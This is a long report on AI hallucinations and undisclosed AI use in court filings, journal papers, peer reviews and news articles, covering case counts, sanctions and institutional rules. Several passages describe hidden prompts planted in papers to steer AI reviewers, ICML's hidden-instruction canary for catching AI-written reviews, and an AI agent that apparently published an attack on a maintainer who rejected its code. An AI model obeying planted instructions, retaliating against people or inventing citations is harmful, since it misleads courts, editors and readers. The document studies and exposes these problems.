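Charlotin's page listed 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that he had identified 2,334 by late November. He includes decisions that discuss AI use in more than a passing reference and in which the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated content. He also includes some decisions where a party alleged AI use but nobody confirmed it, which he calls a judgement call. He does not try to count all fake citations or all use of AI in court. Many entries record only a warning rather than a punishment.

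The Fifth Circuit took a much smaller number, 239, from the same database in February 2026. That figure counts only lawyers in the United States, not judges or people representing themselves. A copy of the database with entries up to 23 January 2026 already had 912 cases worldwide. People without lawyers account for much of the difference. When Vaquill analysed the data in October, 885 of the 1,492 American entries involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers. The lawyer figure is more useful for estimating how often professionals fail to check their work, and the total for estimating the burden on courts.

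Other counts use different rules. Matthew Lee, an English barrister, keeps a UK list that reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In Canada, National Magazine (2026) reports 249 fictitious citations in 138 decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. The courts found or presumed that AI was responsible in 102 of those decisions.

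It is unclear whether the problem is still growing. In *Fletcher* the Fifth Circuit wrote that it was "getting worse—not better". Charlotin's quarterly case counts for 2026 have since fallen from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter, and he mainly credits better models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as older decisions are found. His total rose by 150 between 10 October and late November, so at least 33 of the added cases must have predated the fourth quarter. Late additions could also erase the earlier declines, which are modest.

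The errors are also becoming harder to spot. The Fifth Circuit observed that they are now often false quotations or statements attributed to real cases. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) makes the same point about falsehoods that are difficult to discover. A search for the case name exposes an invented case, but someone has to read the decision to catch an invented quotation. If models now invent fewer cases but still misquote real ones, counts of known errors could fall faster than the errors themselves.

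Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem, "all things considered". They may affect only a small share of all litigation, but nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged, so the database cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

### How penalties have changed

The heaviest penalties now far exceed the $5,000 in *Mata*, but the typical penalty does not. By Vaquill's count, only 158 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers have a significant dollar figure, and the median is $3,000. Professional sanctions, such as suspensions, appear in 116.

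Judges have become more willing to restrict or disqualify lawyers, or to dismiss their clients' cases. In December 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified the lawyer in *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District* and ordered an audit of all past filings, according to Charlotin. The court had found five other cases in which the same lawyer or firm had admitted misusing AI. In April 2026 Alabama's Supreme Court imposed $17,200 in costs, a ban on certain filings and a referral to the bar in *Ibach v. Stewart*. Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use* reports that a Florida appeals court fined a lawyer and referred him to the bar after finding at least 46 hallucinations in his filings.

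The most severe response is to end the case. A federal judge in New York ended one in which a lawyer's filings contained false AI-generated citations, then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, he had given them the "runaround" when they tried to collect. Ending a case is a strong deterrent, but much of the harm falls on a client who may not have known how the lawyer was working. In *Amarsingh*, the court thought dismissal too harsh even though lawyer and client were the same person.

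An English court took that step in May 2025, in *Bandla v Solicitors Regulation Authority*. Bandla, a former solicitor, was challenging his removal from the profession and cited at least 27 cases that the regulator could not locate. He denied using AI and said he had found them through Google. Charlotin records that Bandla admitted in court that he had never read the judgments, and that he did not withdraw them even after learning they were fictitious. The High Court struck out his appeal as an abuse of process and ordered him to pay £24,727 in costs. Citing cases he had never read was sufficient grounds, so the court did not have to decide whether he had used AI.

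Courts are also becoming less willing to accept ignorance of AI's risks as an excuse. The Tenth Circuit gave Amarsingh some credit for filing when AI was new to lawyers. The Fifth Circuit wrote that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, it no longer was. Courts will probably take the Fifth Circuit's view of a lawyer who files an unchecked brief today.

### What a lawyer has to check

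Lawyers who use specialist legal AI tools still need to check the output. In *United States v. Farris* (Sixth Circuit, April 2026), the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, Thomson Reuters's AI tool for lawyers. According to Vaquill, the court warned that the risk remains even when a trusted legal technology company backs the tool. Many of these tools search a legal database first and give the model what they find. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites 2025 research by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading legal research tools. Those products have changed since, but courts still name them in recent orders.

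The errors in these cases suggest five checks for anyone reviewing a filing:

1. Look up each authority at the citation given. In *Mata*, the citation for one invented case led to a completely different one.
2. Read the decision and confirm that it supports the point. One of Hersh's sources held the opposite of what she claimed.
3. Compare every quotation with the original, word for word.
4. Check statements about the evidence and the other side's arguments against the case file. New Mexico's high court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.
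5. Make sure that no later court has overturned the decision. Charlotin has a separate category for briefs that relied on overturned cases.

The person who signs a filing has to make sure somebody has done all this. In *Ramirez*, the invented cases came from a paralegal. In *Garner v. Kadince*, a Utah case, they came from an unlicensed law clerk, and the lawyers said they had not known the clerk used ChatGPT. Both courts penalised the lawyers anyway. How to divide the blame among several signers is a question of liability.

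### Certificates of AI use

After *Mata*, the Fifth Circuit considered a rule requiring everyone who filed documents there, with or without a lawyer, to certify either that they had used no generative AI or that a human had checked the AI-generated text for accuracy. The court published the proposal and received 13 comments from judges, professors and practising lawyers. Many argued that the rule was unnecessary because lawyers were already obliged to submit accurate information. The court dropped the proposal and posted a reminder instead. In *Fletcher* it stood by that decision, writing that the existing rules were "well equipped" for such cases.

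The outcome in *Fletcher* partly supports this, because the court punished Hersh without needing a certificate. It also shows that a signed promise may achieve little, since eight months earlier Hersh, as her firm's managing attorney, had sworn in the other case that the firm had taken steps to reinforce diligence and candour. Lawyers who file briefs without reading them may also sign certificates without much thought.

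Another weakness is that people do not always know they are using AI. A senior crown prosecutor in England cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court in 2026, and two judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the reference came from an AI response generated during an internet search. Someone who thinks of this as an ordinary web search could sign a certificate of no AI use in good faith.

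There is still a case for certificates. Most American entries in Charlotin's database involve people without lawyers, who may never have heard of the rules that the Fifth Circuit relied on. If they had to state on a form whether every cited case exists, they would learn about the duty before they breached it. A certificate also makes later evasion riskier, since a false answer is itself a clear breach.

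Some courts now require certification only from people who have already caused trouble. In December 2025 the Tenth Circuit (2025) ordered a litigant named Moore to state under penalty of perjury, in her filings in that court, whether she had used generative AI, and to verify that every cited case was real. The Ninth Circuit imposed a two-year certification requirement on the firm in *Lnu*. Florida has gone further with a May 2026 rule change that requires filers to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library.

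Florida's wording is better than the Fifth Circuit's proposal because it concerns the citations. The signer does not have to know whether a search engine or research tool counts as AI, and a careful lawyer has nothing embarrassing to declare. But readers learn nothing about how the document was written. That may not matter much when a court is deciding a legal argument, but it matters more for evidence, where the words are supposed to come from a particular person.

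In one of the English cases in the Bureau's search, a police officer uploaded a transcript of interviews with a mother to Microsoft's Copilot and asked for a victim personal statement that would make a judge "weep". In these statements, people describe in their own words how a crime affected them. The Court of Appeal left the offender's four-year sentence in place but said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way, according to Bot Mutiny. A certificate that all authorities exist would not have helped, because the problem was that Copilot, not the mother, had written the statement.

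Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes two other proposals. Shay Elbaum proposes that people attach copies of any unpublished cases they cite. This would force someone to find the decision, although the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of cases that did not exist. Oliver Roberts would require courts to report AI-related sanctions to the body that administers the federal judiciary. This would give a more reliable count than one researcher can assemble from referrals and searches, though it would not prevent any errors.

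### When the error is in the ruling

Judges and arbitrators have also issued decisions that rely on invented authorities. In May 2026 Georgia's Supreme Court dealt with false citations in *Payne v. State*, where Charlotin lists both a prosecutor and a judge as the parties using AI. The court vacated the trial court's order and sent the case back. It imposed an admonishment, 12 hours of training and a six-month ban on appearing before it, all penalties designed for an advocate. In April a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that did not exist, which Charlotin counts as four cases and one scholarly work.

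The allegation in a third case is still unproven. After an Indian tribunal admitted a company to insolvency proceedings, counsel for a suspended director said that only two of the Supreme Court judgments the tribunal cited could be verified. India's Supreme Court treated this as a question of integrity and ordered an affidavit listing the disputed citations.

The opposing side and the judge can catch an invented case in a brief before it affects anyone's rights, but a ruling that relies on one takes effect immediately, and the losing side has to pay for an appeal to challenge it. Later lawyers may also cite the ruling in good faith. The usual remedy is to cancel the decision, which helps the party who appealed but does not penalize the judge who signed it. The certificates that courts have considered apply to people who file documents, not to judges.

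## Scholarly papers and peer reviews

Journals depend on authors to check their own work. Peer reviewers seldom check a manuscript's whole reference list, and most scientific papers have no equivalent of the opposing lawyer, who has a reason to look up every citation in a brief.

### The rule against AI authors

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI, *V. Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, to its recommendations in January. The committee says authors should not list an AI tool as an author and should disclose which tool they used and why. It holds people responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, for citing the right sources and for making sure none of it is plagiarised.

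Longwoods' policy *Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Technology*, adapted from ICMJE's recommendations, bars AI tools from authorship on the grounds that a tool can't answer for whether a paper is accurate, honest and original. The named authors are therefore responsible for the whole work.

ICMJE's section doesn't explain how co-authors should divide that responsibility. But under the rules of arXiv, where researchers post preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed), each author who signs a paper takes full responsibility for everything in it, "irrespective of how the contents were generated".

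### What authors miss

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave two examples of chatbot remarks left in papers, which FlowingData reproduces. In one, the chatbot offers a 200-word summary and asks whether the user would like any changes, which is embarrassing but may be harmless. In the other, it says the data in a table are "illustrative" and tells the author to fill in the real numbers. If nobody does, the paper may report results from an experiment that never happened.

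Invented references are hard to notice because they look like real ones, and even journal editors miss them. The editors of a higher education journal co-wrote an editorial in which at least nine of 31 references were to nonexistent articles or had the wrong journal or authors, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*.

Most invented references come from general-purpose chatbots, according to Aaron Tay, a data librarian at Singapore Management University. He ran 100 references from two specialised academic search tools, Consensus and Undermind, through a checking service, which matched 93 with confidence. Tay looked up the other seven by hand and found that they all referred to real works but had faulty details, such as a missing identifier or an altered title. Like many legal AI tools, Consensus and Undermind search a database before the model writes its answer,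 so ordinary code can reject any citation that is not among the retrieved papers.

That code can't tell whether a paper supports the sentence that cites it. A model may overstate a finding, or cite a study for something it never examined. Invented references should become rarer as researchers move from chatbots to search tools, but these misrepresentations may not. Someone has to read the cited paper to find them, and a reviewer can realistically do that only for the few references that the main claims depend on.

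### How many references are invented

In the largest audit so far, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint repositories and PubMed Central, an archive of mostly biomedical journal articles. They looked up each title in an index built from two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. For the rest, they used a model to discard entries that were not academic works, corrected badly extracted titles, and then searched Google Scholar.

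Some references still had no match, but this was also true before ChatGPT, because of formatting errors and works missing from the databases. The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. Zhao and colleagues treated the earlier level as ordinary error and counted only the excess above it as invented references.

| Collection | Papers | References | Share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
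|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample of recent papers) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. This method can't show which references are fake, or prove that a model produced them. But the timing points strongly to AI, and arXiv subfields with more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more invented references (correlation 0.44).

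On arXiv, the share of papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. The typical case is therefore a reference list that is nearly all real, with one or two entries that nobody checked.

An audit by Maxim Topaz and colleagues, published as a letter in The Lancet, produced much lower figures. The letter's text, reproduced in beSpacific's *Fabricated citations*, describes an automated check of biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the audit found 4,046 probable fakes among 97.1 million references. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one paper in 277 cited a work that didn't exist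 in the first seven weeks of 2026, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

The Lancet team's figure of one in 277 is about 0.4% of papers, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that the share of papers with at least one invented reference had risen by two percentage points or more in every collection. Much of the gap probably arises because the Lancet team checked only references with a PubMed identification number. An article that doesn't exist has no such number of its own, so many fakes would never have entered the sample. Practical Neurology adds that the team estimated how often the references it flagged were fake, but not how many fakes it missed. The steep rise in the Lancet figure therefore matters more than its level, which is better read as a minimum.

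### Retractions and a mass rejection

Journals remove few of these references before publication. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into their journal versions and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references survived. Journals also rarely retract the papers, and had not retracted about 98.4% of those the Lancet audit flagged, according to the news digest Particle.news. A correction may be enough for a sound paper with one bad reference, so the lack of a retraction isn't necessarily negligent.

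Publishers do retract work when the problem is large enough. Springer Nature retracted a machine-learning book after Retraction Watch reported on it, because the publisher could not verify 25 of the 46 references. Tay reports that the retraction notice cited a loss of confidence in the book's reliability.

The Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs major conferences on language technology, had to deal with more than a hundred cases at once in 2026. Reviewers had already noticed many nonexistent references in submissions to that year's conference, and the organisers had rejected those papers. The organisers accepted other papers that passed review and asked for final versions. Since authors no longer had to be anonymous at this stage, the organisers could run the papers through an automated citation checker. Senior organisers then checked every reference it flagged.

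Over 100 accepted papers were rejected after they were confirmed to have cited works that did not exist. In its announcement, ACL expressed regret and acknowledged that some authors might already have booked travel. The association's executive later required the papers to go through the normal resubmission process, which meant the authors lost their places at the conference.

ACL counted a nonexistent reference as a breach "whether human-authored or LLM-generated". This is a good model for other rules because it makes the author's use of AI irrelevant. The case also suggests that references should be checked earlier, since an automated search and a few minutes of human attention caught what peer review had missed. The Lancet team recommends building automated checks into journals' submission systems. The physicist behind the blog 4gravitons (2026) would go further and have authors on arXiv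 cite papers through links that give an error if no such paper exists.

Once several papers have cited an invented article, Google Scholar may give it its own entry, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of these entries. Anyone checking a citation should therefore look for the article itself, since an entry may only show that other papers have cited it.

### arXiv's one-year ban

Dietterich announced arXiv's penalty in a post on X on 14 May 2026. It applies only when there is "incontrovertible evidence" that the authors submitted a model's output without checking it. His examples were invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, including the note about illustrative data. arXiv bans the authors for one year, and after that it accepts their papers only if a reputable journal or conference has accepted them first.

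Dietterich confirmed to 404 Media that one offence is enough for a ban but that authors can appeal (quoted in Gruber, 2026). According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it before the ban takes effect.

arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) a somewhat milder account in July. Software flags suspect papers, and readers can file complaints about those already posted. After the suspension an author can ask for reinstatement. The peer-review condition applies "in a number of cases", depending on the offence, and typically ends after three accepted papers. Dietterich's announcement had stated the condition without exceptions. Anyone copying this rule should write out the conditions for reinstatement before announcing it, preferably somewhere other than social media.

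The ban is harsher in some fields than in others. In computer science, preprints circulate long before journal versions appear, and a complete paper on arXiv can bring status by itself, as the research-integrity specialist Reese Richardson points out in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). A year away from arXiv could seriously damage a young researcher's career in such a field.

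### Objections to the ban

The Next Web objects that the rule will catch only the most careless offenders. Authors can have a model write an entire paper, look up the references, delete the chatbot's remarks and avoid the ban, even if the claims are false or the data invented. They would still be breaking arXiv's separate requirement to disclose AI use, but they wouldn't leave the evidence needed for a ban. The ban is therefore weak as a rule against fronting, but it works better as a requirement to check a model's output. Judging by Zhao and colleagues' figures, careless authors seem numerous enough to justify such a requirement. Because the threshold is narrow, arXiv also avoids punishing anyone based on a detector's guess about style.

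Even an invented reference is not quite incontrovertible evidence of unchecked AI output, because the author may have copied it from another paper. arXiv should accept such copying as a defence to this charge on appeal, or adopt ACL's wording, under which the copying would make no difference.

arXiv's treatment of co-authors is harder to defend. It typically holds all listed authors jointly responsible if they agreed to be listed. Sigurðsson says it would not suspend thousands of people over one paper from a large collaboration, and would leave the collaboration to find and punish whoever posted it. A member of a five-person team could therefore be suspended for a year over a paragraph a colleague wrote, while a member of a large physics collaboration would not be.

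The argument for joint responsibility is reasonable when the evidence is an invented reference or a leftover chatbot remark, because all the authors share the credit and any of them can search for a title or notice the remark. Zhao and colleagues found much lower rates of invented references in larger teams, possibly because more people read the draft, although large teams may differ in other ways. The argument is weaker for placeholder data that has lost its warning note, because only the person who ran the experiment may be able to tell that the numbers are wrong. A fairer penalty would be heaviest for whoever wrote or submitted the passage and lighter for co-authors who can show that they checked their own part.

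Enforcement may be the biggest problem. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier (Gault, 2026). If the 3.6-point rise that Zhao and colleagues measured still applies, roughly 1,450 of those papers contained a few invented references. Richardson doubts that staff can judge so many cases and answer the appeals. He also warns that if arXiv punishes only a few, authors will have little reason to start checking. Anna Abalkina, who also studies research integrity, is more positive about the ban, which she sees as aimed mainly at paper mills (businesses that sell fake or low-quality papers). She notes that research has plenty of rules but few ways to enforce them.

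Moderators could also enforce the rule unfairly. In a comment on the 4gravitons post, Minas Karamanis predicts that a well-known professor will get an email and a second chance, while a postdoc from a less-connected institution will get the ban. The blogger replies that the evidence is too blatant for anyone to trigger the rule by accident. That addresses false accusations, but moderators could still choose which real violations to pursue. Even consistent enforcement would fall mostly on newcomers, since senior authors on arXiv papers with invented references had published 62% fewer papers before 2023 than senior authors on comparable papers. If arXiv published the number of bans and appeals, along with the authors' career stages, outsiders could check whether Karamanis is right.

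arXiv has since added a limit that needs no evidence of AI use. From October 2026 each researcher can submit only two papers a month, because its volunteer moderators could not keep up. It still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

### Fronted peer reviews

A reviewer who submits a model's report under their own name presents the model's judgement as their own. The editor chose them for their expertise and will count the report as an independent expert opinion, though perhaps no expert formed one. Reviews also tend to contain fewer checkable facts than papers, and very few people may ever see them.

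Feeding a manuscript to a chatbot also risks breaching confidentiality and exposing the review to manipulation. ICMJE says that reviewers should not upload a manuscript to an AI system that can't guarantee confidentiality unless the authors have given explicit permission. Retraction Watch has reported on published papers that contain prompts for AI reviewers, such as an instruction to give the paper a good review. A reviewer who pastes such a paper into a chatbot and copies out the answer may be submitting the review that the authors' prompt requested.

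The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered reviewers two policies in 2026. Policy A banned language models altogether, while Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish the review. ICML assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said that either policy was fine. ICML's *Intro LLM Policy* makes reviewers responsible for the full content of their reviews under both policies.

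*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers looked for violations. In the PDF of every submission, they hid instructions that a human reader would not see, directing a model to include two particular phrases in its review. The organisers drew each pair at random from a list of 170,000 phrases, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion. A person then inspected every flagged review, in case the reviewer had merely spotted the hidden text and mentioned it.

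They found 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 Policy A reviewers. They deleted those reviews and removed from the reviewer pool the 51 people who had used a model for more than half of their reviews.

ICML also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions. It requires authors to nominate a reviewer for each paper they submit, and 398 of the 506 reviewers were nominated this way. ICML rejected their papers along with their reviews. Their co-authors had no part in those reviews and could not read them beforehand because reviews are confidential, whereas an arXiv co-author can read the offending paper before it goes out. The objection to arXiv's joint penalty therefore applies even more strongly here.

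The organisers put the chance of wrongly flagging even one Policy A review at one in 10,000, far lower than any AI detector could achieve over so many texts. The flags are strong evidence that a model helped to write the review, but they don't show whether the reviewer had also read the paper and agreed with what the model wrote. Agarwal and colleagues claim only that these reviewers had broken a promise, and make no claim about their intentions or the quality of their reviews.

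The true number of violations was probably higher. Most models followed the hidden instructions more than 80% of the time in tests, but a reviewer could delete the two phrases or paste in the paper's text without them. The method was public knowledge for almost the whole review period, so it mostly caught people who copied a model's answer without much thought.

For its 2026 cycle, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) allowed authors and reviewers to use language models if they disclosed this and took responsibility for the output. After complaints about AI-written papers and poor reviews, ICLR announced that it would use AI detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviewing, then had to find concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. Reviewers whose reviews contained such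 evidence could have their own papers rejected.

In its announcement, ICLR promised to report later on the papers and reviewers it penalised, but it gave no totals. AI Productivity, a website about AI tools, cites an outside analysis that linked 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews to AI. Comparing this figure with ICML's 1% doesn't show which conference had the bigger problem, because the 21% is an estimate for a conference that permitted disclosed AI use, and ICML counted proven violations by people who had agreed not to use AI.

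ICLR's standard is fairer to a reviewer who uses a model carefully, but a competent review written entirely by a model would probably pass. ICML's check would catch that review if the reviewer had promised not to use AI and left the phrases in. Policy B reviewers faced no penalty under this check, even though the policy did not allow a model to form their judgement for them. An editor who suspects that a model did so can ask the reviewer to defend one specific criticism and cite the manuscript page that prompted it.

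## News and opinion articles

News editors often have less to check a writer's work against than judges or journal reviewers do. An interview may exist only in the reporter's notes, and the person quoted may never see the article. Undisclosed AI text has reached news outlets in three main ways. Journalists have published a model's words as a real person's quotation, strangers have sold AI-written articles under invented or stolen names, and well-known people have signed opinion columns that a model drafted. Each needs a different check, because a trusted reporter can file a false quotation, an impostor's story can be accurate, and a columnist can sincerely hold the views in a column that a model wrote.

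### How a summary becomes a quotation

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a popular Python plotting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an AI agent, which had apparently responded by publishing an attack on him. The article quoted him as warning on his blog that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". That sentence isn't in his blog, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. Shambaugh said he had never spoken to the site or written any of the quotations.

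Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, took responsibility. Dupré reports his explanation in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes*. Edwards said he was working in bed with a fever and tried to extract exact passages from his source material with an experimental tool built on Anthropic's Claude Code. When it failed, he asked ChatGPT why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guesses instead that the chatbot couldn't open his blog, which blocks AI programs from reading it, and made up something plausible.

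In April the New York Times's Canada bureau chief, Matina Stevis-Gridneff, quoted the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre as calling politicians who had left his party "turncoats" and telling them to resign. He had not said it. According to the newspaper's explanation, obtained by Cyca (2026) in *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, Stevis-Gridneff had used an AI tool to find Poilievre's latest public remarks. The tool returned links to a video of a speech, along with a summary that looked like transcribed quotations.

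Columbia Journalism Review's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of the 53 posts in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, contained fabricated quotations. Vandermeersch said he had summarised reports with AI tools and worked from the summaries, and that he should have presented the quotations as paraphrases. One of the people he misquoted objected that there were no original words to paraphrase.

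The three journalists went wrong in much the same way:

1. The journalist asks a tool what someone said instead of reading or listening to the source.
2. The tool returns the gist in new words, or invents words outright, in a form that looks like a quotation.
3. The journalist copies the words into notes or a draft, where nothing marks them as a model's any more.
4. The journalist attributes them to a real speech, blog or report. An editor who sees a named source may assume that somebody has looked at it.

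The false quotations are hard to spot because they sound like something the speaker would say. The Times replaced the invented quotation with a real remark in which Poilievre said that constituents should be able to petition to remove a member who switches parties. The invented one was ruder but took the same side. An AI detector is little help when the false quotation is two sentences long and people wrote the rest of the article, as Edwards says they did with his.

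Comparing each quotation with its source would have caught all three errors. Shambaugh's blog was public, and searching a page for a phrase takes seconds. Stevis-Gridneff had a link to the video. Vandermeersch had attributed quotations from eight people to a special issue of the Columbia Journalism Review, but none of them appeared in it.

Outsiders found the errors. Shambaugh knew the words weren't his, and a Dutch freelancer, Menno van den Bos, investigated Vandermeersch. The day after the article with the Poilievre quotation appeared, a reader called Iris asked Stevis-Gridneff on the social network Bluesky where the quotation came from. The Times corrected it more than two weeks later and said the delay occurred because Stevis-Gridneff was not a regular Bluesky user.

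Editing a model's draft does not guarantee that anyone has checked it. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases in the trade publication Press Gazette, includes one at the technology site CNET. Editors there outlined, expanded and edited 77 financial explainers drafted by an AI tool, but CNET still had to issue corrections to 41 of them.

The consequences varied. Ars Technica dismissed Edwards over one article, and the publisher Mediahuis suspended Vandermeersch from a fellowship. The Times said in its correction only that the reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned". It had been harsher with Alex Preston, a freelance book reviewer, and stopped working with him after he admitted that an AI tool had put material from a Guardian review into his draft. Cyca argues that dropping a freelancer is an easy way for a publication to show it has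 standards without closely examining its own processes.

Pugliese's *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I* reproduces the reminder of its AI rules that the Times sent to all its freelancers after the Poilievre error. Freelancers may not submit anything that AI tools have "generated, modified or enhanced". The reminder may prevent another case like Preston's, but a staff member made the Poilievre error.

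Ars Technica's response addressed the cause more directly. The site already banned unlabelled AI-generated material, but Edwards was using AI to collect quotations, not to write the article, and may not have thought the ban applied. *Ars Technica's Newsroom AI Policy* (zdw) now forbids using AI to generate, extract or summarise material that is then attributed to a named source. It also bars reporters from saying they have reviewed material they haven't examined directly. These rules cover the first step, collecting material, and are simple enough for even a sick or hurried reporter to remember.

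### Invented and borrowed names

Editors judge unknown freelancers largely by their published articles, or clips. An editor who sees a clip from a respected publication may assume that it verified the writer's identity. If it didn't, an invented author's first sale produces a genuine clip, which helps to sell the next article. Five clips may then be no better evidence of identity than one, because each editor relied on the previous editor.

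In 2025 Wired, Business Insider, SFGate and other outlets published articles by a freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard. Most contained case studies of named people whose details Press Gazette could not verify. Wired became suspicious after an unusual request for payment and took her story down soon after publishing it in May. It admitted that the story had not received a proper fact-check or a senior editor's review, although first-time contributors should generally get both.

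Other outlets kept their Blanchard articles online until Press Gazette began investigating, after an editor at another magazine alerted it to a suspicious pitch. Business Insider then searched more widely and removed 38 essays in total over doubts about who had written them or whether they were true.

Nicholas Hune-Brown, executive editor of The Local in Toronto, caught a similar writer by checking her earlier work. He had commissioned an article from "Victoria Goldiee", then wondered whether she was in Toronto, since she claimed to have written for publications in so many places. Tobitt reports that Hune-Brown found no trace of her at the Canadian titles she had named. A doctor she said she had interviewed had never spoken to her, and people quoted in her earlier articles told him they hadn't either. Four publications, including The Guardian, removed her work.

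Checking a writer's clips fails when the clips belong to someone else. In June 2026, the magazine Science published an article on how the heartbeat affects the brain under the name of Caroline Williams, an established British science journalist. An impostor had sold it using her name and clips. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* reports that the editors and interviewees had dealt with the impostor only by email. After publication, an AI detector indicated that the pitch and first draft relied heavily on AI.

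An editor who had phoned the people quoted in Williams's earlier work would have heard that the interviews were real. But no one checked whether Williams was the person sending the emails. An editor could have done that by writing to an address on her own website or to another editor who had worked with her.

The article was accurate, so a fact-check would not have exposed it either. The real Williams was still harmed, and wondered how many editors now had her on a mental "do not touch" list. If the article had contained an error, Science could have asked about it only by emailing someone whose identity it did not know.

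Payment exposed Blanchard at Wired, as well as the supposed writer of a column on the gig economy that the Mississippi Free Press published in April 2026. The invoice carried a different name from the byline. The paper's opinion editor then found that the writer's social media links were dead or nonexistent and that the portrait was AI-generated. An invented author has no bank account, so a real person has to request payment. A mismatch between invoice and byline is a good reason to ask the writer about it, but it isn't proof, since honest writers use pen names or invoice through a company.

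Several editors had detected these writers' deception before others published them or learned the truth. Another editor had already detected the Mississippi columnist's. Editors at several magazines, including Nature, separately warned Williams about suspicious pitches in her name, but Science found out only when one of its editors saw her public warning on LinkedIn in September. An outlet that removes an article can help other editors by naming the byline and the reason. The Guardian's notice on the Goldiee article, "removed for editorial standards reasons", would give them very little information.

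Clickout Media, the marketing agency that took over Esports Insider and two other gaming sites, dismissed human staff and replaced them with AI writers that had fake photographs and biographies. A publisher that invents its authors has no reason to expose them, so readers have to judge the publisher itself.

### Columns that a model drafted

In August 2026, two business newspapers treated Ricardo Hausmann's and Stanley Druckenmiller's use of AI very differently. Both are real people, and nobody seriously doubts that they hold the opinions they published.

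Hausmann, a Harvard economist, criticised US tariffs in a Financial Times column that readers complained sounded like a chatbot. Three days after publication, the newspaper added a note disclosing that "AI was used to condense a longer draft of this column" before submission, and that its code prohibits AI in the writing process. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* quotes the note.

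Less than two weeks later, the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller wrote a column in The Wall Street Journal criticizing the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who had once worked with him, for intervening in the bond market. A detector scored the column as 100% AI, and a reporter asked Druckenmiller about it. "Of course I used AI," he replied, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that AI had written the whole column and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

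The Wall Street Journal's editorial page editor, Paul Gigot, defended Druckenmiller's use of AI to write an op-ed. Gigot said it mattered whether the column reflected the author's original argument and whether the author had the standing to make it. Nover (2026), in *Wall Street Journal defends billionaire's use of AI to write op-ed*, reports that the Journal added no disclosure, even after Druckenmiller admitted using AI. LoGiurato (2026), in *The WSJ Crosses the A.I. Rubicon*, reports that some of the newspaper's news staff and its union raised concerns about the precedent.

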